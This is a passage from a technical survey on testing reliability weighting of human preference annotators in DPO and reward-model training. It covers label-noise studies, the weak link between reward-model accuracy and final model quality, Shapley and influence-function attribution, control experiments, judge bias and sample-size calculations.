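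*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows why random reversals are a poor test of weighting. In its simulations, each method estimates a vector that describes what annotators value. The vector's direction determines which response ranks higher, and its magnitude determines how confident the model is. With 10–40% of labels reversed at random, the best methods cut the overall estimation error from 0.63 under ordinary DPO to below 0.40. But the error in direction stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 for every method, so the best methods corrected the model's confidence but hardly changed its rankings. Reversing labels at a single rate also makes all annotators equally reliable, so the test can't show whether weighting identifies the better ones.

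Label noise affects some subjects more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.757. Scores on safety comparisons changed little, while those on reasoning and difficult chat fell further. Careful annotators may therefore be most useful for reasoning and difficult chat.

Correcting for noise can also make the model worse when the labels contain little noise. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO beat the noise-resistant methods on clean labels but lost to the paper's own method as noise increased. The task, writing reward functions for a planning problem, was narrow.

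### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

The easiest way to test weighting is to check whether the reward model predicts held-out labels more accurately. This accuracy is a good guide if the developer will use the reward model to choose among finished answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on the paper's own benchmark, where they have to find the best of four answers.

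Reward model accuracy was a much weaker guide to the final model's performance when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The language model's average test score was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that score to about the same level, near the 60.3 reached with DPO. Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. Comparing weights fairly therefore requires reward models with the same base, and even then a gain of a few points in accuracy may not improve the final model.

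Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, three times each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, but the researchers saw similar trends with other prompts and another judge. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they ignored mistakes about rejected answers that scored below the language model's average. It also predicted improvement better when they measured it on the prompts used to train the language model instead of RewardBench 2.

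Accuracy and answer quality can even move in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly raised one method's accuracy on test comparisons but lowered its win rate. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained with them, while a score that also took the reasons into account correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so they varied too little to predict much.

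Large differences in reward model accuracy do seem to matter. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used four reward models that were between 46% and 78% accurate on a mixed test set, and the more accurate models produced better language models. Reliability weights usually change accuracy by far less than that.

### Tracing one annotator's effect

The most direct way to measure an annotator's effect is to retrain the model without their labels and compare the results. Testing all 227 of MultiPref's annotators this way takes 227 extra training runs, or several times as many if the developer repeats each run to average out random variation. Testing only the few busiest annotators, who matter most, is practical.

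Leaving out one annotator at a time misses contributions that overlap. Suppose a model scores 60 without two programmers' labels and 70 with the labels of either or both. Removing either programmer leaves the score at 70, so each appears to contribute nothing. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what an annotator adds over every order in which the annotators could join, which gives each programmer 5 points.

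Calculating Shapley values directly means training a model on every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 runs for n sources of labels, or 511 runs for nine. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, need only one model per source. If training reaches the exact optimum and takes one source at a time, the changes in log-probability add up:

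log π_S(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + constant

Here πᵢ is the model trained only on source i, the sum covers the sources in group S, and the constant depends only on the prompt.

This shortcut works better for whole datasets than for individual annotators, who rarely supply enough labels to train a model. It also describes training on each source in turn, whereas the usual method pools the labels. If two annotators each prefer response A 70% of the time, DPO on their pooled labels learns a reward gap of 0.85. Training on one annotator and then the other, with the updated model as the new reference, adds the two gaps together for a total of 1.69, which is an 84% preference for A. The values also depend on which reward model scores the results.

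### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing labels without retraining. Min and colleagues applied them to reward models, using the formula given earlier for the metagradient of a finished model. A label with a positive influence score Iᵢ raises the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. With N labels in total, removing annotator k changes that loss by approximately

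−(1/N) · Σ Iᵢ

summed over k's labels. If 500 of 10,000 labels come from one annotator and have an average influence of 0.4, removing them should lower the loss by about 0.02. Min and colleagues scored individual labels and did not add them up by annotator. The approximation is designed for small changes, so a developer should check it by retraining before relying on it for someone who supplied a fifth of the data.

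Min and colleagues made the calculation practical by approximating the inverse matrix in that formula and compressing each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels and an 8-billion-parameter model, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

They tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, after reversing 6.6% of them to favour longer responses. The trusted set contained comparisons in which the better response was short. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 80% of the time. The figure was 71% when they reversed labels to favour flattery and agreement with the user, and about 60% for other scoring methods. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data, and the figure was 62% with a trusted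 set from HelpSteer2.

In Anthropic's original data, people checked the 100 labels whose influence scores for length bias were worst. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 wrong in the random sample. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which labels to check, but automatically reversing all 100 would fix 47 labels and make 38 correct ones wrong.

Min and colleagues also used influence scores to bring a simulated labeller closer to a simulated expert. Both scored responses by combining ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the labeller combined them differently. Adjusting the labeller's priorities with influence scores raised its agreement with the expert by 15.8%, but raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Real annotators may not be able to change their judgement so precisely. A more realistic use of the scores would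 be to show annotators their most harmful labels and explain what the experts saw differently.

### A fair test

A weighted model should beat several controls, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for its gain:

| Control | What it means if this control does as well |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on the same comparisons | Weighting added nothing |
| The same comparisons removed, equal weights on the rest | The gain came from filtering |
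| The same weights, shuffled among annotators | Knowing who the good annotators are did not matter |
| A cap on each annotator's total weight, without reliability scores | The gain came from limiting the busiest annotators |
| Equal weights, with the measurement budget spent on more labels | Measuring annotators was not worth the cost |

The filtering control matters because filtering alone can work well. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an initial reward model, dropped comparisons whose two responses it scored similarly, and reported better final models in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. Gao and colleagues improved their results by removing more than half of the comparisons, though not when errors were completely random. Their filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, a model no developer has. RGPO kept at least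 half of its gain without its weights.

Weights should be shuffled only among annotators with similar numbers of labels. Otherwise, an annotator with many labels may receive a very different weight, which changes the effective sample size as well as the link between weights and quality.

Measuring annotator quality can be expensive. At $0.50 per label, having each of MultiPref's 227 annotators label 100 gold items would cost $11,350, not including pay for the experts who write the answer key. That $11,350 would buy 22,700 ordinary labels, more than half as many as the dataset contains.

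The test itself has five steps:

1. Set aside test prompts and comparisons before estimating any weights. Recruit experts for the test who did not label the gold items or help set the weights.
2. Train the weighted model and every control from the same starting model, and give each the same number of attempts to tune its settings.
3. Repeat each version with at least five random seeds, drawing a new shuffle of the weights each time.
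4. Measure the reward models' accuracy on the held-out expert labels. Then have the experts compare the weighted model's answers directly with each control's, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which.
5. Report the average difference, its uncertainty across both prompts and training runs, and the average length of the answers.

### How tests mislead

If the same experts set the weights and judge the final model, the model scores higher for matching their preferences. For example, if the experts like formal answers, annotators who share this taste get higher weights, the model becomes more formal, and the experts prefer it even if it is no more accurate. A second panel of judges with different training reduces this problem. When answers can be checked, developers can run the code or look up the fact instead.

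Language-model judges also favor some styles of answer over others. Suppose two models are equally good, but the weighted one writes the longer answer on 60% of prompts. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the weighted model wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Length-controlled win rates adjust for the length bias but not for a preference for confident wording or neat formatting.

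A method's win rate can fall considerably when the judge changes. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) proposes a method for deciding during training whether to trust a label, reverse it or treat it as a tie. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat ordinary DPO on 61% of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2 and 77% in Vicuna, a smaller test. When Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, these win rates fell to 57% and 61%.

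Results may also fail to carry over to other models. RE-PO had beaten ordinary losses in every main comparison its inventors ran, and Cho and colleagues then tested it themselves. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback labels, RE-PO won more than half of its comparisons with ordinary DPO on six of seven test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it did so on only one. Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned RE-PO less carefully, so both methods should be tested independently.

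Many reported gains are also close to sampling error. A 40% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 805) = 1.7 percentage points

Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because they often succeed or fail together. If their results differ on 20% of prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a gain has to exceed about 3 points to be statistically significant. Detecting a true gain of 2 points 80% of the time would take about 3,900 prompts. These figures ignore differences between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, this adds a standard error of 1.4 points when the developer trains each version once, or 0.6 points with five runs of each.

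Comparing the two models' answers directly also takes many judgements. If the weighted model is better on 55% of prompts, a judge who never makes mistakes needs about 780 comparisons to detect the difference four times out of five. An expert who is right 80% of the time would prefer the weighted model on only 53% of prompts, and would need about 2,200 comparisons.

The table lists common test results, their likely causes and what to do about them.

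| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is more accurate, but the final model is no better | The extra accuracy concerns answers the model rarely writes, or does not affect policy training | Measure accuracy on the model's own answers |
| The final model wins with a language-model judge but not with experts | The judge favours length or style | Compare answers of similar length and use a second judge |
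| Shuffled weights work just as well | The reliability scores are mostly noise, or annotators are similarly good | Use equal weights, or measure annotators with longer tests |
| Weighting helps with random errors but not with real labels | Real annotators share a bias | Test with biased errors and collect labels from different people |
| The weighted model does worse on clean data | The method distrusts correct labels | Weaken the correction |
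| The gain changes sign between seeds | The effect is smaller than the noise | Add training runs and prompts before drawing a conclusion |
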